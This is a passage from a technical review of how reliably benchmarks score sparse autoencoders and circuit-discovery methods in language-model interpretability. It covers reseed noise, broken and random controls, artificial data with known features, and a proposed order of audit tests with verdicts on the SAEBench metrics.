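The explainer results also allow a rough test for circularity, because Gemini Flash scored both its own descriptions and GPT-4o-mini's. Its own descriptions received lower average simulation scores, at 0.740 against 0.753 on Pythia and 0.672 against 0.709 on Apertus. Gemini Flash could still be biased towards its own descriptions, since GPT-4o-mini's tend to be longer, which may have offset the bias. A better test would also use GPT-4o-mini as the scorer.

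### A shift shared by every latent

The effect of redrawing is more complicated than the ICC suggests. These are the average scores on each draw.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
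| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

Average simulation scores vary by about 0.6 between draws, far too much for independent chance variation across more than 150 latents. They also rise and fall together in the two models, although the SAEs have no latents in common. Something about each draw must have affected nearly every latent. For example, if a draw uses the same random seed for every latent, it may pick texts from the same positions in each latent's list of 100, or show them in the same order. Van der Ben and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, and the averages alone are not enough to identify the cause.

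The pattern matters because the version of the ICC used for draws counts a shift shared by all latents as instability, even though the shift leaves their ranking unchanged. Removing the shared shift, in a rough correction based on the published means and standard deviations, gives an ICC for simulation of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very poor, so the conclusion about individual latents holds.

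One latent on Pythia shows both effects. All five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, with the lowest on the draw that had the lowest average. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the descriptions hardly changed, the variation in simulation scores must come mainly from the texts given to the scoring model. Comparing descriptions therefore can't replace rescoring as a check on stability.

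### Comparing SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs and estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from the design and from each of the four changes. For simulation on Pythia, their main text attributes 59% to redrawing and less than 7% to the design, while their detailed table gives 50% and 2%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus, where the table attributes 15% to the design and 46% to the corpus.

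They conclude that differences between papers' scores may reflect how each paper ran its evaluation. That is a fair warning, but the percentages don't show that the scores are useless for comparing designs. Averaging over hundreds of latents removes most of the noise that is independent for each latent and leaves any real difference between designs. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.756 for a standard SAE and 0.602 for a Matryoshka SAE. With about 250 latents each, that gap is about five standard errors.

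Scoring more latents does not average out a shared shift. The shift should largely cancel when both SAEs are scored by the same process with the same draws, but not when one score comes from another paper. The comparison between designs also depends on the language model. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher than the standard one, 0.675 to 0.637. Each design had only one SAE per model, so a lucky training run could also explain either result.

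### When a new corpus reveals something real

A low ICC after redrawing the examples is always a problem, because the draws are interchangeable. A low ICC across corpora may be acceptable, since a latent that responds to legal language should score differently when the texts are computer code.

One latent on Pythia activated on texts about bacteria and infections in the Pile, and on texts about computer viruses in the code corpus. The descriptions from the two corpora differ, but the latent's simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79. It apparently represents something broader than disease. An auditor who used only general text would have missed that, and averaging over the corpora would also hide the difference.

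Noise is probably a large part of why scores are unstable between domains, since real differences between the domains can't explain all of the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The two datasets are not fully interchangeable, though, because the Pile also includes code and scientific papers.

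An auditor can separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the draw by drawing several sets of examples from each corpus. If a latent's scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus, the corpus has an effect. The published results don't allow this comparison because the study redrew examples only from the Pile. Its corpus experiment also used each latent's 10 strongest texts instead of a random 10 from the top 100.

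### Averages and individual latents

These results need not conflict with Chanin's audit of SAEBench, which found reseed noise of only 0.5% for automated interpretability. That figure is for an average over 1,000 latents, while the ICC is for single latents.

If each latent's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the average over 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of σ/√1,000, or about σ/32. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.002 with a fixed set of latents, which is consistent with noise of about 0.06 in each latent's score. That is enough noise to reorder many latents without visibly changing the SAE's overall score.

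The detection scores from van der Ben and colleagues show the same contrast within one study. Across the five draws, the coefficient of variation of the average was 1.1% on Pythia and 0.3% on Apertus, close to Chanin's figure. Yet the ICC was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, partly because the latents' detection scores were so close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, that a little noise was enough to reorder them.

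Low reseed noise for detection can support a comparison between two SAEs, but it does not justify picking out the "most interpretable" latents. The detection result also doesn't carry over to simulation, where the averages were also unstable. Neither audit changed the scoring model, so Voorhees's experiment still has no full counterpart for SAEBench. An auditor could run one by scoring a panel of SAEs with models from two or three companies and comparing the rankings.

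Researchers who need individual latents, for example to steer a model's behaviour, can average each latent's score over several draws. With a single-draw ICC of *r*, the reliability of an average over *m* draws is *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. Five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model for all four scores, so 14 would take about 17,000. Researchers could make fewer calls by shortlisting latents after a few draws, then rescoring only those on new texts and ignoring their earlier scores.

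## Testing the score against known answers and broken methods

A metric can pass every test described so far without measuring quality, as the example of ranking systems by name showed. To check whether a score tracks quality, an auditor needs methods whose correct order is clear before scoring. The auditor can create control methods that are deliberately broken, randomised or made perfect, or use an artificial model whose builders put in specific features or circuits. The auditor can also score snapshots of one method during training, because later snapshots should usually be better.

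### Breaking an autoencoder on purpose

1. Choose a method that scores well on the benchmark.
2. Make one copy with a single part broken and another with random weights.
3. Write down which metrics should fall for each copy, and why.
4. Score the original and the copies with several random seeds.
5. Compare each drop with the reseed noise.

Chanin did this with a Gemma Scope SAE that has about 16,000 latents. In one copy, Chanin kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so a latent that activates on French text adds another latent's direction, perhaps one for legal language. The other copy has random weights and a threshold that keeps about 125 latents active at a time, as in the original. The table gives averages over three seeds.

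| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Chanin used smaller versions of some evaluations to save compute, so these scores are comparable with each other but not with those in earlier tables.

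The shuffled SAE can no longer reconstruct activations, yet its probing and automated interpretability scores barely change. These metrics use only the latents' activations, not the decoder. They can show that a latent is active on French text, but not that its decoder direction is related to how the model handles French. Someone who wants to steer the model with that latent can't rely on these scores.

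RAVEL, SCR and TPP all use the decoder to change the model's activations, so their scores fall. The drop for RAVEL is about 100 times the noise. The drop for TPP is 0.042, which is not statistically significant because the original's TPP scores had a standard deviation of 0.029 over only three seeds. Chanin is therefore too generous in also counting the TPP drop as a clear pass.

Shuffling every direction is also a crude fault. RAVEL gives the shuffled SAE the same score as the random one, so we don't know whether the benchmark would detect subtler damage. An auditor could shuffle 5%, 20% and 50% of the directions and check whether the score falls at each step.

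The random copy shows where each scale really starts. A classifier that guesses is right half the time, but five latents from the random SAE give an accuracy of 0.744. With 16,000 random latents to choose from, a few will match almost any label fairly well. This accounts for about two thirds of the original's lead over guessing. An auditor can rescale scores so that the random SAE gets 0 and the original gets 1:

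(score − random) / (original − random).

An SAE with an accuracy of 0.80 has a rescaled score of (0.80 − 0.744) / (0.858 − 0.744), or 0.49, even though its accuracy looks close to the original's 0.858.

### Controls that keep part of the training

Chanin's random SAE learns nothing apart from its threshold, so it is easy to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by fixing one part of an SAE at random values and training the rest as usual. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomises the language model instead of the SAE, which tests something different.

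| Control | Random part | What still learns | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin's random SAE | Encoder and decoder | Only a threshold | Any large set of latents scores well |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder | Encoder | The metric doesn't require learned directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The decoder's starting point, which limits later movement | Encoder, and the decoder within limits | The metric requires only partly learned directions |
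| Frozen encoder | Encoder | Decoder and thresholds | The metric doesn't require learned activation patterns |
| Randomised language model | The model under study | The whole SAE | The metric doesn't require a model that has learned anything |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The next table shows their scores for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

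| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

These results don't show that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs. The paper's headline comparison is between the trained SAE and whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because there are only three seeds per SAE.

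Chanin's shuffled decoder also affects how to read the results. Probing and automated interpretability ignore the decoder, so freezing it doesn't randomise the part they measure. For those metrics, the frozen encoder is the better control, and it does noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. With *k* = 5, its probing accuracy was 0.731, against 0.849 for the trained SAE. Chanin found almost the same gap, 0.744 against 0.858, but counted it as a pass for the metric, so the two papers disagree mainly about how to describe the gap.

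The soft-frozen decoder is not entirely random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point lying that close to a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so training almost certainly can't reproduce the feature exactly. But because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of something it has learned. Its similarity to a true feature can then reach about 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3. The RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 under that stricter limit, so the metric does seem to tolerate directions that are mostly random.

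We can't learn much from RAVEL on the other two layers. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, the average of a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1. Perhaps none of these SAEs edited the model successfully, in which case their similar scores are little evidence about whether training helps.

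An automated interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a baseline such as the soft-frozen SAE gets 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each metric, with several seeds where possible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same idea to whether two training runs learn the same directions. In runs with little compute, reconstruction looked converged while the similarity of the learned directions was within 1.5% of the value for random ones.

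Heap and colleagues' control is harder to interpret. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights, then scored the latents by fuzzing, the marked-words test that van der Ben and colleagues also used. Scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. In a further control, they gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a word appeared, and scores fell to nearly chance.

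The high scores for randomised models may be correct. In most randomised versions, latents tended to activate on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe correctly. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent for that word and a judge can identify it. But this means a high score isn't evidence that the model has learned an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring abstractness separately, for example by how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained models but not in those of the randomised ones.

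### Artificial activations with known features

Control methods identify very bad SAEs but can't rank ordinary ones. For that, an auditor needs the true features, which SynthSAEBench supplies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each artificial activation in four steps:

1. Give each of 16,384 features a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. With so many features, the directions must overlap slightly.
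2. Choose which features are active, about 34 on average. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to appear together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and two features with the same parent are never active together.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by a random strength and add up the results.

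The SAE receives only the sums. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Two measures compare the trained SAE with the ground truth. One of them, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of latents and features. It pairs them one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with features 1 and 2, and latent 2 has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 with the same features. Pairing latent 1 with feature 1 and latent 2 with feature 2 gives an average of 0.55. The other pairing gives 0.75, so the MCC is 0.75.

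F1 concerns timing. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations in which its feature is really present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is present in 8 of 100 samples, and its latent is active in 10, including 6 of those 8. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If a lower threshold makes the latent active in 20 samples, including all 8 that contain the feature, recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 0.4 and F1 to 0.57. MCC stays the same because lowering the threshold doesn't change any directions.

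Known features can also test SAE designs. A design called Matching Pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed the artificial activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1, which measure how well an SAE recovers the known features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved while both of those scores got worse. Reconstruction error separated SAEs better than most metrics in the tests of discriminative power, but here it ranks a design that recovers the features poorly above the others. The best F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained information about the features that the SAEs missed.

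### Which SAEBench scores track the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and rebuilt three SAEBench metrics with artificial features in place of human concepts. For example, a probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL, because artificial features have no text to describe and no language model to edit. The table shows Spearman's rho between the SAEs' ranking under each metric and their true ranking.

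| Metric | Rho with MCC | Rho with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, *k* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, *k* = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, *k* = 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, *k* = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR top-100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
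| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well but has trouble distinguishing between good SAEs. With *k* = 16, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing tracks F1 less well than MCC, probably because the classifier learns its own threshold for each latent and so can ignore weak, mistaken activations.

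TPP at its canonical setting of ten deleted latents has no correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. SCR looks good with ten deletions, but its correlation with MCC turns negative at 50 or more, so better SAEs tend to get lower scores.

Chanin tested SCR with a perfect control, an oracle whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 true features, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. Even at ten deletions, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so deleting ten latents also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less. If so, SCR favors SAEs that spread the unwanted feature over about as many latents as are deleted, and the best number of deletions differs between SAEs.

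Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, since each is a legitimate measure of quality. This rule is lenient, because two chances to pass can nearly double the risk of accepting a useless metric. TPP top-500 would also pass, with a rho of 0.60 for MCC, even though its rho for F1 is −0.49.

Sparsity may explain part of this pattern. As more latents are active, F1 falls for most designs while MCC stays level or rises slightly. A metric that simply rose with the number of active latents could therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP top-500 does. The published correlations pool all seven sparsity levels, so an auditor should also compare designs at the same level. The auditor should decide beforehand which truth measure matters, because steering a model requires correct directions, while monitoring it requires latents that activate at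 the right time.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial model. The correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Chanin argues that sampling noise can't explain this difference and sees it as a major reason to avoid SCR.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. If the true correlation were 0.65 in every model, samples of five would often give anything from about −0.6 to nearly 1. The correlation for sparse probing, which Chanin recommends, varied even more on the same models, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an unusual relation between sparsity and MCC in that variant. The oracle result and the negative correlations among the 35 SAEs are stronger evidence against SCR.

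The variants also weaken a control that had worked for sparse probing. Some tasks test for rare features that the SAE has no room to learn, so scores on these tasks should not track its quality. On the original model the correlation was weak, with a rho of 0.23 for *k* = 16 when Chanin included the control SAEs. On two variants, rho rose to 0.67 and 0.73. Chanin suggests that latents for related features substitute for the missing ones. So a good probing score for French doesn't prove that an SAE has a latent for French.

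### How far to trust artificial data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real language model has, how much they overlap or how they depend on each other. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. They defend their artificial data by arguing that it reproduces several findings from real models, including the high quality of Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best MCC and F1 under most changes to the data, although standard SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

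But that defence partly relies on SAEBench, because Matryoshka SAEs got their high scores on its metrics. Using the artificial data to validate those metrics is therefore somewhat circular. This matters most for metrics that pass. SCR's failure still counts against it, because a perfect SAE should not score below an imperfect one on any reasonable data.

Two teams can also rank designs differently on a benchmark with known answers. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own training settings. They averaged each feature's similarity to its closest latent, a measure similar to MCC but without one-to-one matching. Matryoshka SAEs came last at both sparsity levels, with 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.32 and 0.49 for BatchTopK. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, came first with 0.64 and 0.83. In a simpler artificial setup with 3,200 equally common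 features, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only three. The training settings and the measure of recovery apparently change which design scores best.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Training snapshots allow a similar check on real models. An auditor scores each snapshot, leaves out the earliest ones, and fits a line to the remaining scores. If the line slopes downward, the SAE scores worse the longer it trains.

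Chanin found that TPP fell with training in all four SAEs of the mixed panel whenever the evaluator deleted 50 or more latents, but rose in all four with ten deletions. The audit's introduction says that TPP gets worse the more an SAE is trained, which is true only for the larger numbers of deletions. SCR at its canonical setting fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. The first SAE therefore lost about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens in the analysis, about three times the minimum reliable difference measured on a Gemma Scope SAE. The probing metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentangle all rose with training.

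Chanin treats the falling score as a clear fault in the metric. That is probably right, since most other metrics improved and SCR and TPP also had trouble on artificial data. But the score could also be falling because the SAE is getting worse. Training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve on both while its latents become less useful, for instance if specific latents take over the role of general ones. Scoring snapshots on SynthSAEBench would test this directly, because the auditor could see whether MCC rises while SCR falls.

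The opposite result, a rising score, is weaker evidence because almost any measure connected with reconstruction will rise during training. It doesn't establish that the metric measures what people care about.

### Planting a circuit

Circuit researchers can also plant known answers. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The code specifies what each part does, so a researcher can check a proposed circuit against it. According to the paper, compiled models are less realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

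*InterpBench* (2024) uses training to produce models closer to ordinary networks. During training, it swaps activations between inputs and trains the network to change its output as the intended circuit would. The benchmark contains 85 small transformers with circuits from Tracr and one with a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The last has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues later included this model in MIB as the one with a planted circuit.

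Researchers mostly use models with planted circuits to test methods, but an auditor could also use them to test a faithfulness score. As an invented example, suppose a planted circuit has ten connections. The auditor builds four candidates with ten connections each, of which 10, 8, 5 and 2 are correct and the rest irrelevant. If the candidates score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.65, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and Kendall's tau is 0.67. In a real test, the auditor would repeat this with many random candidates, because some connections matter more than others.

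### Earlier tests of explanation metrics

Researchers who explain image classifiers faced these problems earlier. Saliency methods highlight the pixels that a classifier supposedly relied on. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some methods highlighted almost the same pixels as before. Heap and colleagues cite this work as the model for their own check.

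In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Richard Tomsett and colleagues tested the scores used to rank saliency methods. They treated each image as a judge and checked whether the scores put the methods in the same order from image to image. Often they did not, and the results also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. Retrieval researchers run a similar check when they test whether systems keep their order across topics.

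*MetaQuantus* (2023), a toolkit by Anna Hedström and colleagues for auditing explanation metrics, combines noise tests with broken controls. It first makes small changes to the inputs or the model, which should barely change a metric's scores and rankings, and then makes disruptive changes, which should alter them. A metric that gives every explanation the same score passes the first test but fails the second.

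Later work has not always used the two tests together. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how stable explanations are under small changes to the data or the model. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. A method that gives the same explanation for every input has Δ = 0 and a perfect index of 1. Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement tests of correctness, and this example shows why it can't replace them. The SAE audits seem to have developed separately, since Chanin cites neither Tomsett and colleagues nor MetaQuantus.

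### Users as a check on retrieval metrics

Retrieval researchers can check a score's validity without planted answers by testing whether people prefer the higher-scoring systems or search more successfully with them.

Early results were discouraging about whether higher scores help users. In 2000, William Hersh and colleagues found that a ranking formula that did well on test collections did not help people who searched with it. Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer (2006) gave people search results with preset levels of mean average precision, from 55% to 95%. The level had no significant effect on how long people took to find one relevant document, and was only weakly related to how many they found in five minutes.

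Mark Sanderson and colleagues reported better agreement in 2010, after asking a large online crowd to compare results from different systems. People tended to prefer the systems with higher scores, and nDCG matched their preferences best. The studies are compatible, because someone can prefer a better list without finding the first useful document any faster. They also show that whether a metric is valid depends on the task.

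Interpretability researchers can't copy the preference test directly, because a searcher's satisfaction is part of what makes a search system good, but a reader can be satisfied with a false account of a model. In Chanin's control, the descriptions of latents depend only on the encoder, so people who read them would like the shuffled SAE as much as the original. It would be better to test whether the descriptions help people do a task. For example, an auditor could ask people to use the descriptions to predict how the model's output will change when a latent is deleted, then delete it and check. With the shuffled SAE, their predictions should be no better than guesses.

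## Deciding whether a benchmark is fit to be a standard

Few benchmarks would pass every test described so far, and most research groups don't have the resources to run them all. An auditor has to decide which tests to run first and what each failure means, and both decisions depend on what people want to use the benchmark for.

### Matching the tests to the use

Someone tuning a single SAE design needs a score that can rank similar variants by small differences, and those differences have to hold when the variants are retrained. A much noisier score is enough to rule out a clearly worse design.

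A diagnostic tests for one fault, such as absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. If no SAE in the panel has the fault, a good diagnostic gives them all nearly the same score, so a low signal-to-noise ratio doesn't count against it. The auditor should instead plant the fault at several strengths and check that the score changes with the strength.

A metric that is unfit for one use may still suit another. RAVEL's disentangle score could not reliably rank the four Matryoshka variants, but it fell sharply when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so it could be used to check for a badly broken decoder.

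Circuit benchmarks need a stated purpose too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* names no overall winner because different methods did best on MIB's performance and distance scores. The distance score is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to explain a model's errors, because it rewards circuits that share those errors.

### An order for the tests

The order below starts with tests that take little effort and can rule out a metric. "Stop" means nobody should cite the score as evidence until someone has fixed the metric and rerun the failed test. "Judgement" marks limits and decisions that have no published source, and other auditors could reasonably choose different ones. As before, *s* is the standard deviation across random seeds.

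| Step | H100-hours for SAEBench | Failure | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score a published SAE five times | 10 | Average is more than 3.0*s* from the published score | Repair the code or instructions | Judgement |
| | | Gaps of interest are under 3.9*s* | Restrict to larger gaps, or average over seeds | Limit from the SAEBench audit |
| 2. Score broken copies | 12 | A random copy does as well as the original | Stop | Judgement |
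| | | A copy with a shuffled decoder does as well | Restrict to claims about when latents activate | Judgement |
| 3. Compare with known features | Up to 80 | A perfect SAE ranks below ordinary ones, or the score doesn't rise with true quality | Stop | Judgement |
| 4. Score very different SAEs | About 95 | Signal-to-noise ratio is below 2 | Don't rank from single scores | Limit from the SAEBench audit |
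| | | Score falls during training | Repair, unless quality really falls | Judgement |
| 5. Score close variants, trained several times | About 65 | Variance ratio is below 4.1 | Restrict to very different SAEs | Standard 5% test |
| 6. Resample the tasks | None, if per-task scores exist | Swap rate is above 5% at the gaps of interest | Add tasks | Retrieval practice |
| 7. Check the answer key and the judge | Varies | Scores change by more than about 2% without a contributor's unique items | Repair the key | TREC practice |
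| | | A new judge reorders the methods | Use several judges | Judgement |

The hours are estimates based on the audit, in which 20 complete evaluations took about 40 hours on an H100. The estimates for steps 4 and 5 are for the audit's 16 SAEs, with five snapshots of each very different SAE and one of each close variant. The first five steps would take about 260 hours. Chanin's experiments took roughly 700 to 850 hours, and the whole project, including exploratory runs, took two to three times as many.

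Repeating a published score can reveal faults in the software. When Chanin ran SAEBench, a newer version of a standard library had broken the code for RAVEL, and every run failed until Chanin patched it. Chanin then compared nine average scores with the developers' published ones. The largest gap was 0.042, on SCR top-500. The audit describes all the gaps as well within one standard deviation (*s*), which is wrong for this one because *s* was 0.037. However, noise alone can make an average of five runs differ from a single published run by up to 3.0*s*, and all nine gaps are within that limit.

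The five repeats also serve as the baseline for the broken copies, so the first two steps take only about 22 hours. These steps are enough to reject TPP with ten deleted latents, because its minimum reliable difference is larger than its average score and it did not clearly separate a trained SAE from a random one. SCR would fail at the third step because it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 ordinary ones. An auditor could therefore drop both metrics before scoring any training snapshots, which took 500 to 650 hours in the audit.

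The order of the checks should sometimes change. If a benchmark's developers publish per-task scores, resampling the tasks takes almost no effort and can come first. If the answer key was built from earlier methods' results, as with circuits found by hand, checking it should come first, because more repeats can't correct a biased key.

An auditor who tests many metrics should also expect some to pass by luck. Chanin examined 34 metrics on the close variants. Even if none could distinguish the variants, one or two would pass a test at the 5% significance level on average.

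### Verdicts on the SAEBench metrics

The next table applies these rules. The known-features column gives Spearman's rho with MCC on artificial data. Blank cells mean the audits discussed here report no result.

| Metric | Minimum reliable difference | Broken copies detected | Known features | Signal-to-noise, different SAEs | Variance ratio, close variants | During training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
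| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.008 | Random only | | 5.4–6.6 | 8.3 | Rises | Use for both kinds of comparison, but not for claims about the decoder |
| Default sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.035 | Random only (at *k* = 5) | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.2 | Rises | Very different SAEs only |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.004 | Both | | 2.6 | 2.9 | Rises | Very different SAEs only |
| RAVEL cause | 0.075 | | | 1.0 | 0.4 | Nearly flat | Don't rank with it |
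| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Random only | | 1.8 | 4.4 | Rises | Averages over several runs only |
| SCR top-10 | 0.031 | Both | 0.65, but fails the perfect SAE | 3.5–3.9 | 0.6 | Falls for two of four SAEs | Stop |
| TPP top-10 | 0.039 | Neither | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 | 2.3 | Rises | Stop |
| Reconstruction error | | Partly random SAEs | Favours one poor design | 14.2 | Over 200 | Improves | Diagnostic for lost information |
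| Absorption | | | | | | | None yet |
| Unlearning | | | | | | | None yet |

The verdict on sae-probes is provisional because its entry under known features is blank. Chanin tested sparse probing on artificial data, but not with the classifier that sae-probes uses. Running the missing test would be quick, since evaluating one SAE on the artificial tasks takes well under an hour.

Chanin recommends reporting automated interpretability by default, although its signal-to-noise ratio is below 2, the audit's mark for a comfortably stable signal. Its variance ratio of 4.4 is just above the limit, and rounding in the published shares could explain the excess. Reporting the score does no harm if readers know that a small lead in a single run means little.

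Swap rates, discriminative power across datasets, and results with a different scoring model are missing for every metric, so even sae-probes hasn't been put through the full sequence of checks.

SCR might be repairable, but its settings would need to be tightly specified. On one set of artificial tasks, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 when the internal classifier trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. Two research groups using different batch sizes could both report "SCR top-10" and get scores of quite different quality.

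### Spending a fixed budget

Retrieval organisers can cover more topics with the same effort by judging fewer documents for each. Sanderson and Zobel estimated in 2005 that pooling the top 10 results takes 11% to 14% as much effort as pooling the top 100. The effort of judging 50 topics from top-100 pools would therefore cover roughly 350 to 450 topics from top-10 pools.

If the judgments were equally useful, seven to nine times as many topics would cut sampling error by a factor of 2.6 to 3. Voorhees and Buckley's gap of 0.05 to 0.06 for 50 topics would shrink to about 0.02. Sakai estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 requires about 300 topics for mean average precision and over 700 for less stable metrics. This is consistent with Voorhees and Buckley's figure, because with 50 topics an observed lead of 0.05 or 0.06 seldom reverses, but a real lead of that size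 can easily go undetected.

Sanderson and Zobel also warned that shallow pools may not evaluate new systems reliably. One compromise, a judgement call rather than a published rule, is to judge ten topics to depth 100 and use the remaining effort on shallow topics. That leaves enough effort for about 290 to 360 shallow topics, and the deep topics show how many relevant items the shallow pools miss.

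Interpretability researchers may not face the same trade-off. The datasets for sparse probing come with labels, so adding one takes only computing time. Once the language model's activations are stored, sae-probes takes less time for its 113 datasets than the default metric takes for its five (20 to 40 minutes).

sae-probes uses more datasets than the default metric and also trains its classifier differently, so the extra datasets may not be the only reason for its lower reseed noise. With *k* = 1, reseed noise is 0.009 for the default metric and 0.001 for sae-probes. If each dataset contributed equal, independent noise, going from 5 datasets to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/5), or 4.8, and bring it to about 0.002. The number of datasets could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement at *k* = 1. With *k* = 5, the same calculation predicts that noise would fall from 0.003 to 0.0006,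 but the actual figure is 0.002.

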